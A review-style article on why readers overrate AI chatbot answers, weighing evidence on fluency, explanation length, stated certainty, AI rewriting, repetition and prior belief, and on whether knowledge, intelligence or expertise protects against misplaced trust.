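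Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They reused the ratings they had already collected, keeping only those where the two matched, such as "I am not sure" with a low-confidence answer or "I am sure" with a high-confidence one. In these ratings, people distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than they had with the models' usual explanations.

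These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old models by the standards of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these and may justify their wrong answers more convincingly. The effect of length on readers may not have changed much, but that needs testing with newer answers.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, although it varied the type of explanation and not just its length. The participants were high school graduates, who were given difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly.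 Each group had 25 people.

The published accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| An explanation in favour of the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

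People were more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they saw an explanation in favour of it. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative. Their figures do not clearly support "not informative", because acceptance rose more for correct answers than for wrong ones. If the figures are accurate, one-sided explanations also made people somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47%, compared with 44% among those who saw a one-sided explanation.

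Each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgments, so its margin of error is around ten points. The increase in the gap from 8 to 17 points could easily be due to chance. The results don't conflict with those of Steyvers and colleagues, who used a larger sample and found no improvement in people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Both studies suggest that people accept an AI answer more readily when it comes with an explanation. Palod and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

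Arguments on both sides gave the most promising result, as people accepted fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. That format is also longer than a bare answer, so length cannot be the only factor. The information an explanation gives about possible errors may matter more.

### Text rewritten by AI

People tend to find AI-written text easier to read than human text. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI model. They found the human text more readable in only about 30% of cases. They tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, so readers who find a text easy may not suspect that an AI model wrote it.

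It is tempting to study polish by asking an AI model to rewrite a text and comparing the ratings of the two versions. The difficulty is that rewriting rarely changes only the form. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through a chain of 100 AI rewrites, each time asking the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A last rewrite prepared the text for a human reader. In one of their experiments, people read two short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, either in the original or in the rewritten version, and rated them on a scale from 1 to 7:

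| Rating | Very cautious text | Very assertive text |
|---|---|---|
| Author is credible | 3.78 → 4.42 | 3.42 → 4.31 |
| Trust in the information | 3.56 → 4.30 | 3.19 → 4.36 |
| Level of confidence is appropriate | 3.72 → 4.74 | 3.65 → 4.41 |

Credibility rose by 0.64 points for the cautious text and 0.90 for the assertive one. These increases are substantial, but the researchers had written the originals to express extreme doubt and extreme certainty. The cautious text called a link between sweeteners and weight "merely hypothetical", and the assertive one described its claims as "an irrefutable fact". Readers had good reason to distrust both, and the chain of rewrites moved the texts towards an ordinary level of confidence.

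The rewriting also changed what the texts claimed. It added to the cautious text a reference to recent research and a claim that people usually make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day. It cut the assertive text from 54 words to 18 and replaced the claim that sweeteners dictate weight loss with the much weaker claim that people use them to help manage their weight. The weaker claim is more likely to be true, so readers were right to trust it more.

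The higher ratings could come from smoother prose, a more suitable tone, a mention of research or more plausible claims, and the experiment cannot separate these. It also used only one rewritten version of each text. It provides fairly good evidence that AI rewriting can make badly judged prose more credible, but little evidence about the effect of polish when the claims stay the same.

Rewriting also lowered some ratings. In other experiments by Ghafouri and Ferrara, people thought a rewritten news article gave them less of the information they needed to form an opinion, and rewritten personal posts sounded less genuine. A rewritten discussion of whether a university should host a controversial speaker scored 4.46 out of 7 for fairness to both sides, compared with 6.46 for the original. The rewrite had reduced four paragraphs of argument to a tidy list of four priorities.

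The effect of rewriting also depends on the model and the prompt. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that people rated LinkedIn posts as less trustworthy when a small model, Gemma 3, had altered them than when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had. More complex instructions led to higher ratings than the simple prompt "Refine this post." A result from one model and one prompt may therefore not apply to AI rewriting in general.

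*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that authors who edited AI-written scientific abstracts were more confident in their edits than authors who edited human-written ones. Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how readable the authors found the abstracts. Ease of reading may have made them more confident, although people who felt confident for other reasons might also have rated the text as more readable. But when the authors did not know the original source, reviewers were about equally likely to accept the edited abstracts, whether they had started from AI or human text.

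## Which mechanisms can explain inflated ratings of AI answers

People can become more confident in the same AI answer when it comes with a longer explanation or a statement of certainty. The usual explanation for such effects is ease of processing. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people treat fluency and confidence as signs of credibility, and that chatbots sound fluent and confident even when they are wrong. *Beyond "Made with AI"* describes a "Fluency Trap", in which readers keep trusting smooth text as if it still took effort to write.

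For ease to be the explanation, four things have to be true:

1. AI answers are easier to process than whatever people would read instead.
2. Readers feel this ease.
3. They take it as a sign that the claims are true, and not just that the text is well written.
4. It raises their ratings by more than length, detail, stated certainty and beliefs about the source can account for.

### Are AI answers easier to read?

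Ordinary chatbot answers to medical questions often score as harder to read than the alternatives. The usual measure is the Flesch reading ease score, which rises as words and sentences get shorter. Health authorities in the United States recommend a score of about 80 or more for patients. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Dysphonia Patient Education*, ChatGPT's answers about voice disorders averaged 28, compared with 44 for a patient organisation's material and 47 for Google's AI Overview. *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials* reports median scores of 43 for ChatGPT and 51 for existing web pages on breast cancer surgery, although a second formula rated ChatGPT slightly easier. When the researchers asked for simpler answers, ChatGPT's score rose to 74. Newer chatbots also write difficult prose by default. In *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability,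 and readability of AI chatbots*, answers about postpartum depression from four models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged between 25 and 38.

Medical texts written by people for patients are rarely easy to read either. *Comparison of the readability of ChatGPT and Bard in medical communication* cites a survey of 2,585 such texts from medical journals, which found that only 2.1% met the recommended sixth-grade reading level.

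Readability formulas are a poor guide to how easily people read. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 ways of scoring readability against the eye movements of 638 adults who read news articles in original and simplified versions. All 20 were poor at predicting how much the simplified version eased reading. Simple properties of the words, such as their length and predictability in context, mostly did better. The formulas also don't account for headings or bold type.

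In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring reading ease. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles without adding or omitting anything of substance, then estimated reading times with a model trained on people's eye movements. The rewrites were predicted to take slightly less time to read overall (115.6 seconds against 117.1) because they contained fewer words, but slightly more time per word (233.4 milliseconds against 229.9). The rewrites used longer and rarer words, though each was easier to predict from the words before it.

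The model's average error for a single text is about 15 milliseconds per word, several times larger than that difference. Averaging over 496 pairs removes much of the random error, but it would not remove any consistent error specific to AI prose.

Readers' own impressions favour AI text more clearly. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, readers judged the AI version of a pair easier to read about 70% of the time. Whether an AI answer is easier also depends on what it replaces. Good journalism is already easy to read, but a patient who would otherwise read forum posts or a specialist article may find a chatbot's answer much easier.

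### Do readers feel the difference?

Many of the studies cited for this argument did not ask readers how easy the text felt. Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely an answer was to be correct, and Compar:IA recorded which answer people preferred. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) describe a "fluency trap" and place perceived fluency between the AI model and readers' judgments in their causal diagram. But they measured neither felt fluency nor the text features that might produce it. Across their 918 ratings of news fragments, people did not find AI text significantly more or less legitimate than human text.

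*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Fluency Fallacy" as people's failure to tell valid from invalid decisions by simulated agents when a fluent explanation comes with them. The paper proposes measuring this failure as 1 minus the AUC. A high value would show that people are bad at telling the two apart, but not that fluency is the reason.

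Measuring how easy people find material to process can show that a change of presentation worked as intended, but it cannot by itself show that ease caused a change in belief. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* asked authors how readable they found the abstracts they edited, but its main outcome was how much they changed the abstracts, not whether they believed the claims. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), viewers rated both the ease and the credibility of a video. Those who saw a less clear version gave it 57 for ease and 5.8 out of 7 for credibility, compared with 87 and 6.2 for the clear version. However, 126 of them thought someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 22 who saw the clear version, so they may have trusted it less because they suspected tampering.

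### A sign of truth or of good writing?

A reader can enjoy an easy text without believing it. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) points out that familiar things also get higher ratings for liking and importance, and that most experiments on illusory truth do not test whether the effect of repetition is specific to truth. Liking is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Corneille and colleagues found that repetition also made people more likely to say that a statement had been used as fake news. A researcher studying polished AI answers would need to ask about the writing and the truth of the claims separately.

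Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, compared ratings of an easy-to-read text with ratings of a more accurate one. They showed 306 people what appeared to be machine translations from English into Chinese and back. In one version, ChatGPT-4 had paraphrased the original to make it easy to read. In the other, a researcher had restored content lost in that paraphrase, which made it somewhat harder to read. Participants saw the original beside the translation and rated the translation's quality from 1 to 7.

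When the original was a simple story, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher. When it was a passage from Marcus Aurelius, with sentences averaging 72 words, ratings of the two versions differed by 0.02 points (95% interval −0.38 to 0.41). If people rewarded only ease, they should have rated the easier version higher both times. They seem to have noticed missing content when they could follow the original well enough to check. With the harder passage, they may not have noticed what was missing, or their preference for easy prose may have offset their preference for accuracy.

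Mao and colleagues tested the two versions at different times, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Their participants also rated overall quality and could see the original, which chatbot users usually cannot. Mao and colleagues cite a study by Chiesurin and colleagues in which fluent answers seemed more trustworthy even when they misrepresented the evidence.

### Does ease add anything to length and certainty?

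Readability hardly predicted the votes on Compar:IA. Zilinskas and colleagues found that answers with a larger share of long sentences had slightly lower odds of winning (3.6% per standard deviation). This fits a preference for easy reading, but average sentence length made no reliable difference, and voters favoured varied vocabulary. In the study by Cekini and colleagues, the more a rewrite increased the variety of vocabulary, the more it tended to increase predicted reading time per word (a rank correlation of 0.29). If that also holds for French chatbot answers, voters were favouring a feature that slows reading.

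Two other studies found little connection between ease and trust. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people used a chatbot that varied in warmth and in how far it tailored answers to their situation. Warmth and tailoring both raised the Flesch readability score, and tailoring also added 21 words to the average answer, but neither readability nor length predicted the study's confidence measure. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable wording is to a language model. Higher perplexity went with slightly less trust, but the correlation of −0.06 accounts for only 0.4% of the variation in trust. Neither study measured felt ease, and Flesch scores are poor predictors of how people actually read, so these results don't rule out an effect of ease on trust.

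The evidence for stated certainty is stronger, because Steyvers and colleagues changed a few words about certainty and kept the answer the same. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite studies in which confident witnesses seemed more believable than cautious ones, and people learned to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. However, Ghafouri and Ferrara report that AI rewriting raised credibility without a matching change in what readers intended to do.

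### Advice that sounds right

An answer may also seem true because it fits what the reader already believes. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested this with 1,502 US adults. Participants read conversations in which someone asked for health advice and got a reply labelled as coming from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The researchers had prepared the advice and changed only the name of the source.

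One conversation was about cholesterol and another about chest discomfort. Half of the participants saw intuitive advice, such as cutting down on saturated fat for cholesterol and going to the emergency room for chest discomfort. The other half saw accurate advice that most people would not expect, which allowed full-fat dairy with fewer carbohydrates and recommended treating acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely.

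Participants rated the advice from 1 (not at all credible) to 5 (extremely credible). Intuitive advice averaged 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12. The gap was 0.20 points for cholesterol and 0.48 for chest discomfort, and it did not differ reliably between the three sources (p = 0.45). The human nurse averaged 3.53, ChatGPT 3.21 and the AI nurse 3.13, so the source affected credibility about as much as intuitiveness did. Intuitiveness mattered more than the source when participants said, on a four-point scale, whether the patient should follow the advice. It made a difference of 0.28 points, while the human nurse led the AI sources by about 0.15.

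Landrum, interviewed in *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026), called this a clear example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that matches one's beliefs. Expected advice may also be easier to process, but nobody rated how easy it felt. It can also be reasonable to doubt advice that conflicts with what one has learned. For chest pain, people had good reason to prefer the intuitive advice, because an unnecessary trip to the emergency room is usually less harmful than an untreated heart attack. This may be why the gap was larger there.

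The experiment shows that people can rate correct AI advice too low because it surprises them. All the advice was accurate, so the experiment cannot show that people are worse at spotting errors in advice that fits their prior beliefs.

In a third conversation, about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, the advice had a conservative, liberal or neutral slant. If people favoured advice that fitted their politics, the effect of the slant should have depended on how they voted, but there was no sign of this (p = 0.98). This was a weak test, because the typical participant saw no political bias in any version.

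The human nurse's lead also counts against the idea that people overrate AI answers because they trust machines more than people. So does an experiment by Altay and Gilardi, cited in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, even when they were true or a person had written them. But *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions an MIT study in which patients often trusted AI medical advice more than clinicians' advice, even when the AI advice was wrong. Trust in machines therefore seems to vary with the setting, and people who trust a chatbot less than a nurse can still trust it too much.

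### Better understanding

Clear writing can raise ratings legitimately, by helping people understand the text. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), 4,563 people answered multiple-choice questions about difficult texts. Those who read an AI-simplified version answered 48.2% correctly, compared with 44.3% for those who read the original. For biomedical articles, the gain was 14.6 percentage points. On five-point scales, simplification also raised people's confidence in their answers by 0.24 and their rating of how easy the task was by 0.33.

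The questions tested comprehension, not belief. If better understanding also explained higher ratings of AI answers, people should get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a reader who understands a wrong answer is more likely to notice the error. Steyvers and colleagues found no such improvement with longer explanations. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of correct chatbot answers at 3.77 on average and incorrect ones at 3.62, a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. This small gap suggests that readers can tell little about an answer's accuracy from its text, even when they understand it. For example, someone who knows nothing about marsupials can understand the capybara answer perfectly and still miss its mistake.

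### Where repetition comes in

Repetition cannot explain why someone believes a claim the first time they see it, but AI use can involve several kinds of repetition. The evidence on all of them comes from experiments without chatbots, and some of it is easier to apply to AI use than the rest.

A chatbot may give its conclusion at the start of an answer and again at the end. The closest evidence on the effect of this repetition is a study by Koch and Zerback, in which repeating a claim within a newspaper interview made it more believable but also made readers suspicious. A reader who has just seen the conclusion will probably notice the repetition, so it is hard to say how much the repetition would increase belief. Repetition could have contributed to the effect of longer explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, if those explanations restated the answer.

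Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer may ask the same question again, and hearing the claim twice may make it seem more true, even if the wording changes. A matching second answer may also be weak evidence that the claim is true, because a chatbot that was guessing might have said something else. But if the chatbot has learned a mistake, it may repeat it every time.

People may also put the question to several chatbots. Suppose three systems each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is 98%:

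> 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 = 0.98

If the systems always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no information and the chance stays at 80%. Systems that learned from similar text probably share some errors, so the true figure is probably between the two.

People may partly confuse hearing a claim often with hearing it from many sources. In an experiment by Weaver and colleagues, an opinion seemed more widely shared when a single speaker repeated it. The experiment did not measure whether the opinion seemed true, and applying the result to chatbots is an extrapolation. A chatbot answer can make the distinction even harder to draw. As Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out, a search engine gives readers a set of documents to judge, while a chatbot merges them into one text. The reader may not know whether a claim in that text came from five independent sources or from one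 that the others copied.

The laboratory evidence applies best when someone reads a claim in an AI answer and sees it again days later, perhaps in a colleague's email. *The Trajectory of Truth* found that a single earlier reading still raised truth ratings after a week. After that long, someone who read a claim in an AI answer may have forgotten that it came from a chatbot, along with any doubts they had about it. Applying the finding to AI answers mainly assumes that people remember a claim from a long answer about as well as they remember a single sentence in an experiment.

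### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease on first reading | Easier text raises ratings of right and wrong answers | Small effects of print and syntax in some experiments | Failed replications; readability barely predicts votes | Vary ease but keep claims, length and certainty the same |
| Repetition | Claims gain when people meet them again | Many experiments with single statements | Cannot explain belief in a claim that is new to the reader | Repeat some claims from AI answers days later |
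| Fit with prior belief | Expected claims gain, whatever the source | Intuitive health advice seemed more credible | Political slant had no more appeal to voters who shared it | Measure beliefs first, then vary the claim |
| Length and detail as signs of knowledge | Extra text raises ratings even without new reasons | Longer explanations raised confidence | Length did not predict confidence in one chatbot study | Compare empty padding with real reasons |
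| Expressed certainty | "I am sure" raises ratings | Strong effect when the answer stayed the same | An extremely assertive text gained credibility when AI rewriting toned it down | Vary only the statement of certainty |
| Trust in machines | Naming an AI source raises ratings | Patients often preferred AI medical advice in one study | People trusted a nurse more; AI labels made headlines seem less accurate | Put different source names on the same text |
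| Better comprehension | Ratings separate right from wrong answers better | Simplified text improved understanding | Longer explanations did not improve discrimination | Measure comprehension and discrimination together |

Expressed certainty has the best direct evidence as a cause of inflated ratings, followed by length and detail, although nobody has yet separated the effect of word count from the effect of the reasons given. Ease of reading on first exposure is a plausible cause, but most of its support comes from experiments on single sentences, where the effects are small or uncertain. It is therefore a weaker explanation than its popularity suggests.

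### An experiment to separate ease from length and certainty

A suitable experiment would show people 32 answers from the same unnamed chatbot, half of them wrong, and ask how likely each one is to be correct. Most questions would be trivia that few people know. Some wrong answers would contradict themselves, so that a reader who understood them properly could catch the error. Each answer would exist in eight versions, combining two levels of three features:

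- **Ease:** short, direct sentences in a clear layout, or tangled sentences in a single block. Both would make the same claims in about the same number of words.
- **Length:** the answer with one reason, or the same text plus three sentences of padding. The padding would add no reasons and would not restate the answer.
- **Certainty:** "I am sure" or "I am not sure", assigned at random to right and wrong answers.

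A separate group would rate how easy each version felt to read, how well written it was and how knowledgeable its author seemed, because the main participants might start to discount ease if they had to rate it. The ease ratings would also show whether padding makes an answer feel harder to read. If it does, the experiment would not have completely separated length from ease.

The explanations predict different patterns:

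| What drives the ratings | Easy instead of difficult | Padded instead of short | "Sure" instead of "not sure" | Gap between right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Higher | Same or lower | Same | Same |
| Length | Same | Higher | Same | Same |
| Certainty | Same | Same | Higher | Same |
| Comprehension | Higher for right answers, lower for wrong ones | Same | Same | Wider in the easy version |

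More than one of these explanations could be true, and the design would estimate each effect separately. If people rated the easy versions higher for writing but not for truth, they would be noticing the ease without taking it as a sign of truth. If the easy versions did not feel easier to read, the experiment would have failed to test whether ease affects ratings.

Changing the wording might also change a reader's impression of the author. A second version of the experiment could therefore keep the wording fixed and vary how fast the text appears. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* reports that display speed affected how comfortable people found the text to read. If display speed changed truth ratings in the same way as wording did, ease of reading would be a more convincing explanation.

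Ease may affect ratings only when people can compare easy answers with difficult ones, so a study should show one group a mixture of both, a second group only easy answers and a third only difficult ones. To detect an effect as small as the one Reber and Schwarz found for print, the second and third groups would need about 930 people each. The mixed group would need about 465, if people's average ratings of easy and difficult answers have a correlation of 0.5. The total is about 2,300 people, and testing whether ease changes the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers would probably require more people.

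## Does knowledge protect?

A reader who knows that capybaras are rodents should catch the error in the polished answer, however neat its layout. General expertise might also help, since a zoologist could use it to assess claims about animals they have never come across. An intelligent or careful reader might resist the effects of easy reading and repetition on any subject, even without knowing the facts.

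### Falsehoods people know to be false

For decades, psychologists assumed that repetition affects only claims people are unsure about. In their meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues treated this uncertainty as a condition of the effect, but hardly anyone had tested the assumption. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) tested it in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* by adding claims about well-known facts to the usual two-phase experiment. One of the false claims was "A date is a dried plum", which many people can correct, since a dried plum is a prune.

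"Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth" (Fazio et al., 2015) found that repetition made falsehoods seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer. It measured knowledge in two ways. One used norms, which record how many people in an earlier survey could answer each general-knowledge question. A falsehood could count as known if 60% of those people had answered the matching question correctly. The other was a multiple-choice test at the end of the experiment, which showed what each participant knew. Participants rated truth on a scale in the first experiment and answered "true" or "false" in the second.

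Brashier, Umanath and colleagues used the same design in 2017. In one of their experiments, 42 students rated falsehoods from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Falsehoods that a student could correct averaged 2.77 when new and 3.12 when repeated. Those that a student could not correct averaged 3.89 and 4.15. Knowledge lowered the ratings by about a point but did not reduce the effect of repetition. Even when repeated, falsehoods that students could correct stayed on the "false" side of the scale on average.

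The final test can underestimate or overestimate what people know. Someone who has read "A date is a dried plum" twice may choose "date" later, even if they knew the right answer before. But a multiple-choice question displays the right answer, and someone who recognises "prune" there may not think of it when they read only the false statement.

### Does ease or knowledge come first?

Fazio and colleagues compared two models that Schmidt and Heck later tested. In one, people first consult how easy a statement is to process, and in the other they first consult their knowledge. In both models, people guess if neither gives them an answer.

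With K for knowledge and F for ease, as before, and G for the probability that a guess is "true", the probability of calling a false statement true is:

> ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G
>
> knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Suppose that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge 60% of the time and guesses "true" half the time. Suppose also that ease decides 20% of the time for repeated statements and never for new ones. The models then predict these shares of "true" answers:

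| Statement | New | Repeated, ease first | Repeated, knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 20% | 36% | 24% |
| True | 80% | 84% | 84% |

The models make the same prediction for true statements, because ease and knowledge both lead to the answer "true". Their predictions differ only for false statements, and the difference is clearest when people know the facts very well. If the person in the example always retrieved the right knowledge, repetition would raise acceptance of a falsehood from 0% to 20% under the ease-first model and have no effect under the knowledge-first model.

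Fazio and colleagues tested both models, and the ease-first model fit their data better. In their review, *The illusory truth effect*, Udry and Barber (2024) write that repetition increases belief even in claims that contradict what people know.

### The ease-first model in doubt

Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer challenged the ease-first model in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, 2025), arguing that the original comparison had been unfair to the knowledge-first model. In that model, F and G affect the answers only through the combination F + (1 − F) × G, so many different pairs of values make the same predictions. Shechter and Klauer replaced F and G with one value for new statements and an added boost for repeated ones.

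They also allow for people retrieving their knowledge less often when a statement is false than when it is true. If someone knows that nocturnal desert animals sleep during the day, a true statement of this fact matches their memory directly. A statement that the animals sleep at night is a poorer reminder of the fact, and the person also has to notice the conflict.

Shechter and Klauer then reanalysed seven data sets from six papers, including both experiments by Fazio and colleagues. The ease-first model usually fitted better than the original knowledge-first model, but once they revised the knowledge-first model, neither was clearly better overall. One data set favoured the ease-first model and one the revised knowledge-first model. The data that had seemed to show ease overriding knowledge therefore could not show which model was right.

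Shechter and Klauer therefore ran two new experiments. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods that almost anyone would reject. Repetition raised acceptance by 0.37 standard deviations for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, while the ease-first model fitted them poorly, even when they let repetition add a different amount of ease to implausible statements.

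In the second experiment, 126 students in Germany read a hint before each statement. Before "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", for example, some read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not, while others read something irrelevant. The relevant hints made students much better at telling true statements from false ones. The knowledge-first model again fitted the data better than the competing model.

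This second result is less convincing, because the knowledge-first model also differed significantly from the data (p = 0.001). The relevant hints did not reduce the effect of repetition, although the model implies that people should rely less on ease of processing when they know more. Repetition also affected true statements more than false ones, which neither model predicts. This may be because repetition helps people retrieve facts they already know, whereas both models assume that it affects only ease.

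Schmidt and Heck's results lean towards the ease-first model, unless people know different amounts about true and false statements. Shechter and Klauer assume something close to that exception. The ease-first model could therefore still explain judgments of ordinary trivia, but it did badly when Shechter and Klauer tested it with very obvious falsehoods.

The 2015 finding holds whichever model is right. In the example with 60% retrieval, repetition raises acceptance of a known falsehood under both models, though by only four percentage points if knowledge comes first. People can know a fact and still fail to think of it when they need it, as most do when they answer the question about Moses and the Ark.

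People may also misjudge what they already knew. *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024) reports four experiments in which 773 participants judged whether they had known each trivia statement before the study, rather than whether it was true. Repetition can make people think they already knew a statement. Someone who feels they already knew a claim in an AI answer may have first read it only the day before.

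### Older readers

Older adults may use their knowledge more consistently. Brashier and colleagues compared students with people aged between 66 and 83. In their first experiment, participants judged truth immediately after reading the statements. In the second, they read the statements twice and judged them one to three days later. The table shows how much repetition raised the ratings of false statements, on the scale from 1 to 6:

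| Group | Known to be false | Not known to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Students, first experiment | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Students, second experiment | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Older adults, first experiment | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Older adults, second experiment | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Older adults knew more than the students, answering 63% of the questions correctly in the first experiment against 40%. But that does not explain the result, because the researchers classified each statement by what each participant knew. They suggest that older people have used their knowledge more often and organised it better, so they retrieve it more easily. Older people may also prefer to rely on what they know because their memory for recent events is weaker.

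The evidence for a difference between the age groups is fairly weak. A test of whether knowledge reduced the effect of repetition more for older adults was barely significant in the second experiment (p = 0.048) and not significant in the first (p = 0.153). Older adults also did not show complete immunity. Neither of the small rises in their truth ratings for known falsehoods was significant alone, but combining the two results gives a p-value of about 0.03. When older adults did not know the answer, repetition influenced them about as much as it influenced students.

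### Claims that contradict strong beliefs

People might also resist a claim because it conflicts with a view they care about. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, tested this with Americans who accepted the findings of climate science. Participants read some claims that fitted climate science and some that fitted climate scepticism, and 15 minutes later rated the truth of old and new claims from 1 to 6:

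| Claims | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Fit climate science, first experiment (47 people) | 3.57 | 4.32 |
| Fit scepticism, first experiment | 2.88 | 3.37 |
| Fit climate science, second experiment (110 people) | 3.70 | 4.56 |
| Fit scepticism, second experiment | 3.18 | 3.78 |

In the second experiment, repetition moved the average rating of sceptical claims from the "false" side of the midpoint to the "true" side. It also raised ratings of claims that participants later identified as sceptical. Even the 36 people a survey classed as "Alarmed" about climate change rated the sceptical claims higher with repetition (3.50) than without it (2.97).

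Jiang and colleagues conclude that repetition had a similar effect on sceptical claims and on claims that fitted climate science. Truth ratings rose less for sceptical claims in both experiments, but the difference was not significant, and the studies were too small to rule out a real one. In the first experiment, repetition raised ratings by 0.25 points more for claims that fitted climate science, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.67.

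These experiments test conviction more than knowledge, because a person can be deeply worried about the climate and not know whether a specific claim about it is correct. Half of the sceptical claims in the first experiment were true, so believing them more was not always a mistake. The results show that disagreeing with a claim's general message gives little protection against the effect of repetition, but they don't show what happens when someone knows the fact that refutes the claim.

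### Intelligence and thinking style

Intelligent people might be less affected by repetition because they reason better, or more affected because they take in and remember more on the first reading. *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences* (De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, 2020) reported seven studies with 2,196 people, six using trivia and one using political headlines. Repetition raised judged truth in all seven.

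The researchers then tested whether the size of the effect was related to several traits. One measure, the Cognitive Reflection Test, consists of problems with a tempting wrong answer that people have to resist. In the table, a higher Bayes factor is stronger evidence that a trait has no link with the effect:

| Trait or test | People | Bayes factor for no link |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 606 | 21.0 |
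| Desire for quick, firm answers | 207 | 10.5 |
| Self-rated intuitive thinking | 1,074 | 10.6 |
| Self-rated analytic thinking | 1,074 | 21.0 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 1,258 | 7.8 |

A few individual studies found a link, but the results were inconsistent. People who described themselves as analytic showed a larger effect of repetition in one study and a smaller one in another.

These are fairly strong null results, although the studies measured each person's susceptibility imprecisely. The three studies that tested intelligence used only ten old and ten new statements per person. If they were typical in other respects, Zajdler and Schnuerch's formula gives a reliability of about 0.46, so a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.14. With 606 people, the researchers would probably have detected that but could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.10.

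Intelligence may still help people judge truth. De keersmaecker and colleagues measured how much more people believed repeated statements than new ones, not how well they told true statements from false ones. An intelligent person may know more facts and so reject more false statements, while repetition still raises their truth ratings as much as other people's.

### Experts and wrong AI answers

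Expertise could help people judge AI answers even if intelligence does little to protect them against repetition, because experts can compare an answer with what they know, and many laypeople lack the knowledge to do this. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated medical answers written by doctors or by an AI model, and could not reliably tell which were which. They rated the doctors' answers about the same as AI answers that physicians had judged inaccurate.

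A little knowledge can even mislead people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people agreed with 78% of wrong AI answers and 67% of correct ones when they saw no explanation or source. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot study, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary questions. But they show that readers may prefer a wrong answer because it seems more plausible than the right one.

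Xu and colleagues compared experts with laypeople in an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that could explain its reasoning in plain language. These explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for bad advice. Medical students followed wrong advice more often than experienced doctors did.

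If the two figures for laypeople are changes in percentage points, the benefit and harm of explanations cancel out when the AI is right about 62% of the time. Explanations from a more accurate AI would help laypeople on average, but would still make its mistakes more harmful.

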